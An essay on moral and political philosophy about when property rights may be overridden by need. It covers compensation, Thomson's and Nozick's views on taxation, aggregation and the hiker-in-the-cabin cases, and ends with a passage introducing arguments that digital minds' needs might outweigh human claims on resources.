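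It may seem more promising to say that Peter's right survives, but it is hard to specify what he would then have a right to. Schauer treats payment for land as an example of a surviving right, and Da Silva thinks the hiker would owe the owner nothing unless the owner's right was still operative. But if Peter's right was to that particular towel, it is a right to something that no longer exists. If it was a right to the towel or its price, it faces Thomson's objection that money would be enough to satisfy it. A defender would have to say that Peter has one right throughout, which first requires Nora to leave his towel alone and then, once she has ruined it, requires her to make up for that. This describes her duties rather well but doesn't explain why she has the second one.

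Gardner holds that the reason behind the duty survives. His critics do not mention that this view can explain why Nora owes Peter both a payment and an explanation. There is more than one reason to leave Peter's towel alone. He needs something to dry himself with, and a new towel or its price will meet that need. He is also the person who should decide what happens to his things. Money doesn't serve that reason, since Nora has already made the decision for him. The best she can do now is tell him what she did and let him decide the rest, such as whether to take the money, ask for a new towel or forget about it.

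Bedke (2010), in *Explaining Compensatory Duties*, rejects the idea that duties to compensate derive from intrusions on rights or from breaches of duties not to harm. He derives them from a single duty either not to harm or to compensate for the harm done. Nora harms Peter and pays him, so she fulfils this duty. Nothing needs to survive the taking, because she fails in the duty only if she refuses to pay. The difficulty is again that a rich man could burn the chairs for amusement and fulfil the duty by sending a cheque. Bedke can say that some other duty forbids this, but if that is a duty to leave other people's property alone, the hiker seems to be under it too.

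### When nothing is left over

Some duties, when overridden, require neither compensation nor regret afterward. Suppose a surgeon lets five patients die because she could save them only by killing a sixth person for his organs. She may have had some duty to rescue the five, but she owes nobody compensation for not killing the sixth, and she needn't feel bad about her choice. Da Silva, who takes this example from Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert, asks how it differs from the missed dinner.

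Nozick calls what remains after a justified infringement a "trace". The term comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which is surprising if Thomson was right to read that book as forbidding any infringement of rights. Da Silva argues that three conditions are necessary for a trace, but does not try to establish that traces exist.

The overridden duty must rest on something besides the value of doing good. Suppose that on your way to a promised lunch you pass people building a parade float who could use your help. You can walk on without owing them an explanation. The surgeon's duty to rescue the five was also only a duty to do good. A duty to leave other people's property alone seems to rest on something more, though a utilitarian would say that it too exists only because it makes people better off.

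The agent must also have owed the duty to somebody, though she needn't know who. The hiker, for instance, has never met the cabin's owner. Da Silva wants the condition to include people whom the agent could foresee affecting only as members of a group. In one example, a murderous government spares certain workers only because they have jobs in a polluting factory. The factory's owner is right to keep it running, but he should feel compunction towards the people it harms, including later generations.

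The last condition is proportion, meaning that no trace remains if the considerations in favour of an act vastly outweigh those against it. Da Silva's example is the comic-book hero Hawkeye, who promises to go to a party and misses it because he is saving the world. The party is a success, and the host doesn't notice his absence until she sees the news. According to Da Silva, Hawkeye needn't feel compunction or even explain, because people can't feel a minute amount of regret amid such relief and morality can't require the impossible.

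This condition creates a problem in the towel and cabin cases. A human life is worth far more than a towel, and Da Silva concedes in a footnote that if lives weigh heavily enough against property, the owner might be due nothing. The more the taker had at stake, the less she would owe, so if Peter's towel had saved ten cyclists, Nora would owe him less than if it had saved one.

That can't be right about money, though it may be true of compunction. A towel costs the same however many people it saves, and Nora can pay for it however happy she is. Hawkeye's host suffered no loss for him to compensate. But if Hawkeye had stopped the villain by crashing his neighbour's car, the neighbour would still need another car, and the people who benefited could easily afford to buy it.

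## What can override a property right

Nora could take Peter's towel to help the bleeding cyclist, but not to dry her dog. If the only cloth on the line had been a christening shawl knitted by Peter's great-grandmother, people might disagree about whether she could use it even for the cyclist. So whether Nora may take something seems to depend on why she needs it and what it means to its owner. Thomson discussed both in her 1977 article because she thought Nozick had overlooked them when he condemned redistributive taxation.

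### Nozick on taxation

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* argues that only a minimal state is justifiable, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. On this view, a state violates citizens' rights when it forces them to help others. So unless a taxpayer has agreed to it, the government may not take even a little of his money to buy medicine for a stranger who will die without it.

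Thomson accepted part of Nozick's argument for this conclusion. Suppose Alfred has a headache, and Bert owns an aspirin that he does not want Alfred to have. There might be more good in the world if Alfred took the aspirin, but Thomson agreed with Nozick that this alone would not entitle anyone to give it to him.

A utilitarian might answer that infringing a right is itself bad, and that giving away Bert's aspirin therefore does more harm than good. But suppose a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. If you refuse, the villain will infringe five rights, each as stringent as the one you would infringe by killing Charles. A utilitarian who counts infringements as bad must then tell you to kill Charles, which Thomson thinks you surely may not do. She credits Nozick with noticing this problem.

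None of this rules out redistributive taxes. The good a tax does may not justify it alone, but it might together with something else, such as somebody's desperate need. Thomson thought that to condemn every such tax, Nozick had to assume that property rights are infinitely stringent. The locked box is a counterexample to that assumption, since the rescuers may break it open to save the child. They may not kill you to get the drug, because your right not to be killed is much more stringent than your rights over the box.

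Nozick may not have believed that property rights were infinitely stringent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he called rights "side constraints" on action, but left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He also suggested that we might cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering. Thomson thought that saving one cow would be enough to justify a pinch. She had the impression that he hoped to avoid the question of how stringent rights are at the start of the book, and had forgotten it by the time he discussed government. In *The Realm of Rights* she was more charitable. She couldn't believe that he thought it impermissible to kick a man in the shin to save four lives, and suggested his side constraints would have to be "more or less spongy".

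*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, argues that Nozick implicitly adopted a restricted rather than absolute conception of natural rights. That would clear him of the mistake Thomson suspected, but he would then need another reason to think no redistributive tax is ever permissible. He could say that only a catastrophe overrides a property right, but even Lomasky, who according to Chapman believes in a "maximally weighty duty" not to harm others by infringing their rights, lets the hiker into the cabin to save her life. If preventing one person's death is enough to override a property right, many taxes that pay for hospitals will be permissible too.

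Making all property rights very stringent also creates what Sobel calls the "Problem of Trivial Infringements". Smoke that drifts over your garden lands on your property even if it does almost no harm. If your right against that is as stringent as your other property rights, hardly anyone may light a fire or kick up dust.

Thomson was arguing about an ideal state in which everybody had acquired their property justly. Nozick admitted that injustices lie behind the distribution of property in existing states. Thomson concluded that his book has no practical lesson about redistribution in those states, since a tax there may well not conflict with anyone's property rights.

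### When the owner refuses

In the original case of the locked box, which Thomson calls (A), the rescuers can't reach you. In case (B) they telephone you, and you say no. Taking the drug seems more suspect in (B), but it isn't obvious why. If the rescuers in (A) knew that you would refuse, they would be acting against your wishes there too, although you had never expressed them. Thomson infers that people who think the rescuers may take the drug in (A) but not in (B) must be assuming that in (A) you would probably have agreed.

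She then asks how much a refusal should count. Suppose a toothpick on your desk is in no way special to you and, by some peculiarity of nature, we can save a life by snapping it in two. We ask, and you stubbornly say no. Thomson thinks we may snap it anyway. Refusing would be indecent, whether out of stubbornness or because you think "What is that child to me?"

But suppose we can save someone's life only by burning the last remaining photograph of your dead mother. Thomson felt "considerable sympathy" for the view that we may still burn it, but she rejected that view. She admitted that it is "not morally splendid" to value a piece of property more than a human life. But if you do, and for no morally suspect reason, she thought we must sometimes leave the property alone and let the person die. So if the box and the drug are immensely valuable to you, the rescuers may not take them in (B).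 They may not take them in (A) either, unless they have reason to think you would consent. She was relying on readers to assume that the drug in (A) was not that important to you.

Thomson proposed a principle, which she called (T), to explain the difference between the toothpick and the photograph. According to (T), the more a person values others' not breaking or taking a thing, the more stringent his right that they not do so. The need to save a life can override your right to the toothpick but not your more stringent right to the photograph. She also mentioned another explanation, that we could pay you for a toothpick but not for something of immense value.

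Thomson said that she had no real argument for (T), but thought we should expect it if rights come from people's interests. Most of us care more about our lives than our arms, and more about our arms than our furniture. (T) would explain why our rights to them have the same order of stringency.

If a man treasures everything he owns, (T) seems to put his whole house off limits to rescuers, while allowing them to take his easygoing neighbour's property. Thomson noted that a full statement of (T) would have to allow for irrationality and for "preferences immorally inculcated". That may deal with a miser who loves each of his coins, but it is less help with an old pharmacist who has collected medicines for forty years and keeps the last sealed bottle of its kind in the locked box. His hobby is neither irrational nor wicked, but it is hard to believe that a child should die so that he can keep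 the bottle.

In the later book, Thomson instead based stringency on the Aggravation Principle, which holds that a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement makes things for the claim holder. She meant how bad the infringement actually is for him, which may differ from how bad he thinks it is. The pharmacist, for example, may overestimate what he would lose.

How upset the owner will be doesn't matter either. Suppose all but one of the teacups you inherited from your grandmother have been broken, and you have steeled yourself against losing the last one. Thomson thought your claim to it was just as stringent as if you were going to grieve. She therefore amended the principle to leave out distress that depends on what a person believes. Otherwise, people who get upset easily would have stronger rights than stoics. But she still thought it mattered that the teacup was the last of the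 set, because of what it meant to you. So she presumably thought that losing something you have good reason to treasure is bad for you, however you feel about it afterwards.

### Needs and colour televisions

Thomson used the toothpick example to reply to Nozick. She argued that if Jones will die without something we can provide only by taking it from Smith, who places little value on it, then we may take it even if Smith objects. Government agents may do the same, and she found it hard to see why that wouldn't count as a redistributive tax.

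Thomson read Nozick as treating other people's needs like an expensive consumer good, such as a colour television. If buying a television would leave you with barely enough to live on, you must decide whether it is worth it to you, and you can't take the money from somebody else. On her reading, Nozick would say the same to people who want to save a stranger. Thomson answered that the cases differ when taking is the only way to get what you want. You may take Smith's toothpick if that is the only way to save Jones's life, but you may not take his money for a television, even if you have no other way to get one and he has plenty.

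Thomson admitted that she had no account of what separates needs from mere wants, and said only that if a man will die without something, he needs it. That is enough to refute the view that property rights are infinitely stringent. But much of what governments pay for, such as schools and spectacles, is neither a matter of life and death nor much like a colour television, and the toothpick example is little help in deciding how to pay for it.

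### Eight willing people and two who refuse

Thomson's state of eleven citizens is a harder case. One citizen is sick and needs a drug. Either of two others could easily provide all of it, but both refuse. The remaining eight can save him from their own supplies if they are willing to be left with barely enough, so nobody has to take anything from anyone.

Thomson imagines Nozick giving up the claim that property rights are infinitely stringent and still objecting. He might say that Smith's right to his toothpick was overridden both because Jones needed it and because we had no other way to save him. If you have plenty of a drug that Jones needs and Smith has only a little, you can't take Smith's to give to Jones. Nozick might conclude that the eight can't take from the two if they can save the sick man themselves.

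Thomson thought this was a hard question. She pointed out that the situation is unstable. Suppose that if any one of the eight dropped out, the remaining seven couldn't manage. By the imaginary Nozick's reasoning, the seven could then take what they needed from the two. So the eight would benefit from drawing straws and having the loser announce that he had changed his mind. If somebody told them about this rule, one of them might change his mind in earnest. A moral theory would be odd if it required them to give up most of their own supplies unless they were lucky enough to hear about the rule. Thomson was sure that this was relevant to the answer, but admitted that she did not see clearly how.

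The possibility of cheating is a weak objection. A man who only pretends to have changed his mind can still contribute, so the eight can still save the sick man without taking anything. A man who really changes his mind poses a more serious difficulty, because he makes it permissible to take from the two merely by becoming as unhelpful as they are.

Thomson's own reason for taking from the two was that the citizens should fairly share the burden of saving him. She also mentions Thomas Nagel's suggestion that asking people to contribute voluntarily can itself be too demanding. Many people would find it easier to have a tax deducted than to decide every month whether to be generous.

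But Thomson's later book makes it harder to defend taking from the two. There she says that, however weak a claim is, we may not infringe it to produce a large benefit if we could produce that benefit, or a comparably large one, without infringing any claim. This is very close to what she had imagined Nozick saying. The eight have such an alternative, since they can use their own drug. A defender of taking from the two would have to say that this alternative is not comparable, because it leaves eight people with barely enough. That may be right, but it makes the answer depend on how badly off the eight would be. If using their own drug to save the man would only slightly inconvenience each of them, they would have to use it instead of taking from the two.

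Mack (2006), in *Non-Absolute Rights and Libertarian Taxation*, accepts that somebody in dire straits through no fault of his own may trespass or seize what he needs to get out of them. But he emphasises "how precarious is the path" from there to a tax for rescuing such people. One reason is that the hiker has to use that cabin or die, whereas a government could leave any particular taxpayer alone and the hospital would still open. The government can answer that it has to take the money from somebody and that it is fair to take some from everyone, which is again an argument about sharing burdens.

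### Taking to reduce inequality

Thomson ended the 1977 article by stressing that all her examples were about meeting human needs. Taxation simply to reduce inequality, she wrote, "is a wholly different matter", though she did not say it was wrong. If everyone has enough food and medicine, and a government taxes the very rich to help the moderately rich, nobody has a need like the child's that could override the taxpayers' rights.

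*The Realm of Rights* contains a different view of taxation, on which a tax may not override any property right. Thomson argues there that legitimate law creates property. When she bought her house, she could not have acquired her rights over it without also acquiring a duty to pay the taxes on it. If a state had no such tax and later introduced one, its homeowners would have been liable to that change from the start. She thought the tax would do them no wrong, other things being equal. They would not be equal if the tax were unjust, and her example is a special tax on land owned by Jews. But on this view it is not obvious that a fair tax needs to meet anyone's urgent needs. If a legitimate legislature taxed people to reduce inequality, it would be relying on a duty they already had as owners.

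*Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* also treats the issue as a question of what owners have a right to. If a person has full moral ownership of a resource, no tax on owning or using it is just, but some taxes are compatible with various slightly weaker kinds of ownership. People who follow John Locke in thinking that property rights exist before any law will find this harder to accept. According to *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, they think taxation infringes moral entitlements to property, though perhaps sometimes permissibly. The question of what could override a taxpayer's right therefore arises mainly for these Lockeans.

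### How much good is enough

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson tried to say more generally when people may infringe a claim. She began with the thought that it must do sufficiently more good than harm, but saw that this gave no special place to the person whose claim it was. So she revised it to what she called the Tradeoff Idea:

People may infringe a claim if, and only if, those who benefit would gain sufficiently more than the claim holder would lose.

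What counts as "sufficiently much" more depends on how stringent the claim is. The worse the infringement would be for the person who has the claim, the more stringent the claim is and the greater the benefit has to be. You may kick a man in the shin to save four lives. But a surgeon may not cut off one person's leg to save another's life, or take somebody's spare kidney for a patient who will die without it, even though dying is much worse than losing a leg or a kidney.

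Most claims to property are closer in stringency to the shin case than to the leg case. The last photograph of your mother is harder to place, and someone could accept the Tradeoff Idea and still burn it to save a child. But a claim to an ordinary object can also be extremely stringent. Thomson imagines a man whose disease would make a kick in the shin fatal, and says his claim not to be kicked is at least as stringent as his claim not to be killed. Similarly, if Peter were having an asthma attack and Nora snatched his only inhaler, she would infringe a claim much more stringent than his claim to a towel.

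Thomson calls the Tradeoff Idea "grossly oversimple". Besides whether the same good could be done another way, we have to consider other people's claims. You may not kick a man to save five lives if he will stumble against his neighbour and send her over a cliff. And if your brakes fail and you can only choose whether to run over Lewis or Michael, you may toss a coin, although nobody will be better off than if you had simply picked one. She concludes that her revised Tradeoff Idea describes how much a claim counts when there are no such complications.

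On Thomson's view, your claim to the drug is overridden by how much good the drug would do the child, not by a more stringent claim of the child's. She denies that people have a claim that others save them. If the patient who needed a kidney had such a claim, it would be very stringent, since he will die if the surgeon does nothing. It would be more stringent than a healthy person's claim to keep a second kidney, so the surgeon would be permitted to take the kidney. Since the surgeon may not take it, Thomson concludes that the patient has no such claim. Failing to help can still be wrong, and she thinks it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child.

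### Adding up small benefits

Suppose Nora takes Peter's towel to dress a statue, and ten thousand passersby enjoy the joke. Each of them gains very little, but together they might gain more than the cyclist did. Thomson thinks we may not add up benefits this way to justify infringing a claim. "Where claims are concerned," she writes, "the numbers do not count." Under her High-Threshold Thesis, an infringement is permissible only if at least one person's gain is large enough to justify it on its own.

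In an invented case, fumes from a leaking pipe will make a thousand people ill for a day unless Nora blocks the leak with Peter's towel. Suppose that losing the towel reduces Peter's well-being by 1 unit, and that overriding his claim to it takes a benefit of 20 units.

| What Nora does with the towel | People who benefit | Gain for each | Total gain | Permissible if we add? | Permissible under the High-Threshold Thesis? |
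|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the cyclist's bleeding | 1 | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |
| Dresses the statue | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | yes | no |
| Blocks the pipe | 1,000 | 19 | 19,000 | yes | no |

The thesis gives a plausible answer about the statue. It also explains why we may not kill one person to save billions of others from a minor headache, which Thomson thinks is wrong on any view. But its implication about the pipe is hard to accept. Nora has to leave the towel on the line even though the fumes will make a thousand people sick, yet she could take it if the fumes were going to make just one person slightly sicker than any of them, so that the towel was worth 20 to him.

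This is the main objection to refusing to add up gains across people. Thomson considers a version in which we could spare billions of people a pain by causing one person the same pain. She suspects that people who find the numbers troubling are thinking that the one person ought to volunteer. Perhaps he should, but that would not entitle us to force him. Similarly, she thinks people ought to give blood, but that we may not take it against their will.

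That is a good reply about blood but a less convincing one about towels. In the 1977 article, Thomson had argued that we may snap the toothpick *because* it would be indecent of you to refuse. If Peter were at home and refused to lend a towel to save a thousand people from a day's illness, that would be indecent too. She could answer that saving a life is a large enough benefit by itself to justify snapping the toothpick. But then the indecency of refusing plays no part in the justification. Thomson hoped her readers would accept the thesis, but she knew some would not, and she did not rely on it in the rest of the book.

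Some philosophers take a position between always and never adding up harms to different people, which Liao and Lim (2024) call Limited Aggregation in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. Hart writes in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation* that it seems self-evident that lesser harms to many people sometimes outweigh greater harms to a few and sometimes don't, but that building a coherent theory on this has proved surprisingly difficult. One approach, which Hart develops, is to ignore harms that are sufficiently small compared with what is at stake on the other side, so that no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

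This approach's implications for property are less clear. Peter's loss is so small that the amusement of people passing the statue might count as comparable to it. If so, a big enough crowd would entitle Nora to take the towel. To avoid that, a defender would have to compare each person's benefit with the amount needed to override Peter's claim, rather than with his loss. A benefit of 19 would then be close enough to count, but a benefit of 1 wouldn't.

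Thomson thinks a good chance of a benefit can justify infringing a claim. You may kick one man if doing so will very probably save another man's life, even if the second man then dies anyway. She measures the advantage you give the second man by multiplying the size of the benefit by the increase in its probability. She suggests that the High-Threshold Thesis should presumably require a large enough advantage for at least one person. This issue matters for taxation because governments often spend money on reducing small risks to large numbers of people.

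Suppose that exactly one person in a town of 100,000 will drown this year unless the government builds a flood wall, and that everyone is equally likely to be that person. If a life is worth 1,000 units, the wall gives each resident an advantage of 0.01 units, far less than the 20 needed to override Peter's claim to his towel. If we may not add these advantages together, the government may not take even a towel from anyone to build the wall, although the wall is certain to save a life.

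## Whether payment makes a taking permissible or only follows it

Most people would agree that the hiker may burn the cabin owner's chairs provided she pays for them, but "provided she pays" can mean either that burning them is permissible only if she pays or that it is permissible anyway and she owes payment afterward. Ordering dinner in a restaurant is an example of the first. If you have no money, or plan to leave without paying, you do wrong as soon as you order. Riding in an ambulance, in countries where ambulances charge, is an example of the second. An injured man who throws the bill away wrongs the ambulance company, but nobody would say that he should have stayed on the pavement.

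If the hiker is like the injured man, the blizzard alone justifies her breaking in, and by doing so she acquires a duty to pay. Failing to pay would be a separate wrong and wouldn't make her entry wrong. We can call this the debt reading. If she is like the diner, payment is part of what makes breaking in permissible, so someone who can't or won't pay may not break in. We can call this the condition reading.

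The difference between the two readings is easy to overlook because an honest hiker who can afford to pay will send the same cheque on either one. The compensation thesis fits the debt reading, since Spafford defines it as a claim about a remedial duty that people acquire by infringing a right. Someone could accept it without any view about what made the infringement permissible.

### The right to be reimbursed

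Both readings appear in Thomson's 1977 article. Her main account of the locked box fits the debt reading. The child's need overrides your rights, and the rescuers will "have later to pay" you. If you refuse the money, their act is just as justified.

Thomson considers payment as a condition of permissibility when she asks why the rescuers may take a box that matters little to you but not one of immense value. She prefers to explain this by principle (T), on which your right is more stringent the more you value the thing, but she notes that someone who rejects (T) could appeal to payment instead. You have a right that nobody break your box without your consent. On this alternative explanation, you would also have a more complex right that nobody break it without your consent and without reimbursing you for at least some of the cost, and the child's life overrides the simple right but not the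 complex one. The rescuers can easily pay for an ordinary box and so respect the complex right. If the box is of immense value to you, they may be unable to pay even a meaningful part of what you lose, and then they would violate the complex right by taking it.

To compare the two rights more easily, let B stand for "they break the box without your consent" and R for "they reimburse you".

- The simple right is a claim that not-B.
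- The complex right is a claim that not-(B and not-R).

Leaving the box alone respects both rights. Someone who breaks it infringes the simple right and can then respect the complex one only by paying. Thomson infers the complex right from the duty to pay, but a defender of the right could also use it to explain that duty. The rescuers would then have had one duty all along, which they could fulfil at first by leaving the box alone and, after breaking it, only by paying you.

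This resembles Gaus's suggestion that an emergency turns the owner's right into a right to payment. But Thomson's owner also keeps the simple right, so a stranger who breaks the box for fun and pays for it still violates one of the owner's rights.

Thomson had "no objection" to the complex right and imagined that it was more stringent than the simple one. In a footnote she added that it surely wasn't infinitely stringent, though she gave no example of what would override it. She didn't think she needed the complex right, because (T) already explained why the rescuers must leave some things alone.

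Neither explanation seems complete for another of Thomson's examples, in which we can save a life only by destroying all the beautiful works of art in the world, and the owners refuse. Perhaps nobody could reimburse them, and they certainly value what they own. But even if a very rich rescuer compensated every owner to their satisfaction, everyone else would still have lost the art.

### Three hikers

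Suppose three hikers reach three identical cabins in the same storm, and each will freeze unless she breaks in and burns £400 worth of furniture. Anna has savings and intends to pay the owner. Beth would pay if she could, but she has no money and little prospect of getting any. Carla has savings but does not intend to pay.

On the condition reading, the condition must concern something already true of the hiker when she breaks the window, such as her ability or intention to pay. It can't be that she actually pays. Suppose Anna sets off down the mountain with a signed cheque in her pocket and an avalanche kills her. It would be absurd to conclude that she should have stayed outside three days earlier.

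| Hiker | Payment is only a later debt | She must be able to pay | She must intend to pay if she can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | may enter | may enter | may enter |
| Beth | may enter | may not enter | may enter |
| Carla | may enter | may enter | may not enter |

Requiring the ability to pay gives the worst results, since it keeps out Beth and admits Carla. Beth's case also makes trouble for the complex right, which she will infringe if she goes in, because she will use the owner's things and never reimburse him. We could explain why the rescuers must leave a treasured box alone only by supposing that saving one life does not override the complex right, and only one life is at stake in Beth's case.

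A defender could reply that the complex right is less stringent when the owner would lose only a few chairs. This reply is plausible and would let Beth in, but it makes the stringency of a right depend on how much its owner would lose, which is very close to (T). If we need something like (T) to deal with Beth, we may as well use it to explain the treasured box too, and then we no longer need the complex right. This is a better reason to prefer Thomson's main account than any she gave.

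If payment had to be possible before anyone could infringe a right, it would also be hard to justify infringing a right to life, because nobody can pay the dead. Lomasky thinks this can be justified when, for example, a terrorist using a child as a shield is about to destroy a large part of a city with a bomb. He thinks a marksman should shoot through the child. People who disagree will probably object to what the marksman does to the child, and it would be odd for them to object instead that the marksman cannot pay for it.

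Beth may still have a debt. Lomasky says that nobody could justify taking welfare payments back from people who have barely enough to live on, but that recipients who escape poverty should contribute to the fund that helped them. Similarly, the cabin's owner could reasonably wait for payment until Beth has a job.

Carla is a better case for the condition reading. Unlike Beth, she could satisfy the condition by changing her mind, so imposing it on her seems less harsh. Lomasky writes that backpackers may help themselves to a cabin owner's property if they intend to restore the balance afterwards. He doesn't say what a backpacker without that intention should do.

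Imagine that Carla radios a mountain rescuer and tells him her plans. He should tell her to get inside and to pay the owner when she gets home. If she says she doesn't intend to pay, he should still tell her to get inside. In discussing the locked box, Thomson suggested that an infringement is wrongful only if the agent ought not to act, and it is false that Carla ought not to go in. The rescuer may think very badly of her, and it would be impermissible for her not to pay afterwards, but going in is still permissible.

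The owner would be wrong to keep Carla out, but this is weaker evidence for the verdict than the rescuer's advice. In a 1980 article that Lomasky quotes, Thomson imagines a switch that would coat all the furniture in fireproof foam, and says that it would surely be wrong for the owner to press it. It would be wrong even if he knew that Carla would never pay. But he also shouldn't press it on a burglar who would freeze without a fire, because we may not let people die to prevent small wrongs.

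Payment may matter more when the taker's need is less serious. Lomasky suggests that infringing a right requires a stronger justification if the victim can't receive compensation. A walker who has twisted her ankle in the rain and is in pain but not in danger might be justified in breaking a window and lighting a fire if she is going to pay, but not otherwise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a taking is permissible only if it benefits the taker at least ten times as much as it harms the owner, after counting any payment. The owner of a burned chair loses 4 units from the loss of the chair and 1 more from having a stranger decide what happens to it, which money doesn't restore. A walker who won't pay then needs a benefit of at least 50, while one who will pay in full needs only 10. If getting warm and dry is worth 30 to her, her permission depends on whether she pays. A hiker whose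 life is worth 1,000 meets the threshold whether or not she pays. So the condition reading could be right about the walker even though the debt reading is right about Carla.

### Paying double

Rupert is very rich. He comes across a cabin and takes a liking to it. He forces the lock, moves in for good and sends the owner twice what the place is worth.

He has respected the complex right, since he has more than reimbursed the owner. But he has also infringed the simple right, and nothing overrides it. Like the colour television in Thomson's reply to Nozick, the cabin is something he wants but doesn't need. Thomson doesn't mention repayment there, but a promise to pay double for the television would not make it a need. On her view, then, payment can't replace the need that overrides the owner's right.

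If Rupert liked the cabin so much that having it was worth 60 units to him, and its owner lost only the 1 unit that money can't restore, he would easily pass the test that the walker passed. To exclude him, we have to add that only needs count, which requires a distinction between needs and wants that Thomson didn't draw.

Rupert might say that the owner would have sold the cabin for half as much. Lomasky considers a man who would gladly accept ten thousand dollars to let someone paint a moustache on his picture of Immanuel Kant. His willingness doesn't entitle anyone to pay the money into his account and start painting. The hiker's need justifies her entering the cabin, whatever the owner would have agreed to. She could go in even if a sign on the door forbade entry during an avalanche or a nuclear holocaust.

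Real need doesn't always make a taking permissible, even when the taker pays generously. In another of Lomasky's stories, a company called Rachel's Rescue Service has built a hostel next to the empty cabin. It charges about ten times what a hiker would have to pay for damage to the cabin. A hiker who can afford the hostel breaks into the cabin instead and gives its owner triple damages. The owner and the hiker both end up better off, and Rachel had no right to the hiker's business. Lomasky thinks the hiker has still wronged the owner, because he could have saved himself without infringing anybody's rights. Lomasky would probably judge differently if Rachel demanded 80 per cent of the hiker's assets and future earnings.

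Lomasky is stricter with a man who goes into the mountains because he enjoys danger. The man has now broken into a cabin during forty-three blizzards, and he always pays generously. Lomasky thinks the man wrongs the owner by breaking in, even though he would otherwise die. It is hard to believe that he ought to stay outside. He seems instead to have done wrong by setting out.

Lomasky rejects this, arguing that it can't be wrong to intend to break in if breaking in is permissible. But deliberately creating an emergency can be wrong, even if one may then do what the emergency requires. Someone who knowingly promises her only banana to two people does wrong when she makes the second promise, although she can't be required to hand over two bananas.

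Gaus, in his chapter of Chapman's edited volume, discusses a woman much like Rupert, who says she can take whatever she wants from anybody for a high enough price. Lawyers distinguish property rules, under which she must get the owner's consent first, from liability rules, under which she may take the thing and pay afterwards. She treats every property rule as a liability rule whenever it suits her. Gaus thinks the owner still has a complaint even if she pays enough to cover his annoyance and anxiety as well as the thing itself, because she has made a decision that was his to make.

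Gaus supports this with a case in which the victim loses nothing. You have promised an old friend to tutor his hopeless son, and a colleague who ignores your requests for privacy barges into your house and ends the lesson early. You are delighted, so she has no loss to make up. He thinks she has still wronged you, because she interfered with what you were doing and couldn't justify it to you.

### What compensation can put right

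Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, holds that compensation puts right an injury to someone's person or property that would be wrongful without it. But he denies that a society may do whatever it likes to people so long as it compensates them, so his view helps Rupert less than it first appears to. He divides policies into those permissible without compensation, those permissible only with it, and those impermissible even with it. In the first group, for example, a state may close a filthy restaurant without compensating the owner, or quarantine smallpox patients without paying their lost wages.

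The policies that are permissible only with compensation fit the condition reading. That reading is more plausible for governments than for hikers like Beth, who can't wait until they have the money. A government that wants land for a road usually has time to raise the money, and if it can't afford to pay the owners, it can build the road later or not at all.

Gaus holds that compensation restores moral equality between the parties only if the infringement was justified. If the hiker and a vandal each burn £400 worth of furniture, both owe the owner £400, but paying it restores equality only for the hiker. Even the owner can see the point of letting people in dire and unexpected need use his property and pay later, whereas nobody could justify the vandalism to him. This difference gives Gaus an answer to Montague, who found it implausible that both should owe compensation.

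These views are easy to confuse because "compensation can right a wrong" might mean that paying makes an act permissible or that paying makes up for an act that was wrong. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, is mainly concerned with making up for wrongs. She distinguishes two claims:

- The strong compensation claim is that full compensation is enough to right a wrong and restore the moral situation completely.
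- The weak compensation claim is that compensation can repair the harm a wrong has done, but cannot fully restore the moral balance.

She attributes the strong claim to Goodin and quotes Feinberg (1970) as saying that compensation can "restore the moral equilibrium". She uses Gaus to illustrate the weak claim.

Hayenhjelm defends a version of the strong claim with two examples. Members of the Bullingdon Club, a student dining club, supposedly wrecked restaurants after their annual dinners and paid generously for the damage, but since they went on doing it year after year, they can hardly have been sorry. In the second example, a child breaks an antique gramophone he knew he shouldn't touch and offers its owner his whole seashell collection. The shells cover almost none of the loss, but the offer shows that he is sorry. Hayenhjelm calls this apologetic compensation and thinks it can right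 a wrong without a separate verbal apology.

Hayenhjelm and Gaus disagree less than this suggests. Gaus denies that a transfer of resources can right a wrong, but he leaves room for forgiveness. The seashells help because of what the child means by them, and their value hardly matters. Hayenhjelm accepts that the apologetic part rights the wrong, but insists that the child has to act and not just apologize in words.

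Her argument also counts against treating payment as permission to act. Nozick proposed that people may impose a risk on others if they commit beforehand to compensating anyone harmed. Hayenhjelm replies that apologetic compensation can only come after the act, because it expresses regret for the act and an intention not to repeat it. People can offer only money beforehand, or as Peter Railton put it, "a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Rupert could one day repent and make proper amends for taking the cabin, but planning to do so wouldn't have made the taking permissible.

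The hiker can't offer apologetic compensation in the full sense either, since she did nothing wrong and would break in again if she had to. Her case is closer to another of Hayenhjelm's examples, in which a society agrees to build a nuclear power station and compensates the people who live beside it. Members of that society can sincerely regret exposing those people to more risk than everyone else without regretting the power station, especially if they take care not to choose the same people next time. The hiker can likewise be sorry that it had to be this man's chairs, and can check the forecast before she goes out again.

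## Whether the needs of digital minds could override human property rights

All the takings discussed so far have been for the sake of human beings. Shulman and Bostrom think computers may one day run minds that gain far more than humans do from the same resources. If so, the needs of those minds might justify taking a power station in the same way that a person's need justifies taking a towel.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds could outdo us. Anyone with spare hardware could copy one quickly, and it would need no food, housing or medicine. On fast hardware it might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so live through years in a single day. Humans get bored with their pleasures, but engineers could design digital minds that don't. They might even design pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Humans may not have evolved such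 pleasures because no single meal affects an animal's chances of reproducing as much as a few moments in a fire, which can end them. The other four ways are preferences that are very easy to satisfy, unusually strong preferences, superhuman friendships and achievements, and a size of mind that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than a human brain does.

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human being alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The digital minds would get 120 months of life in total, compared with one for the human. They think this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

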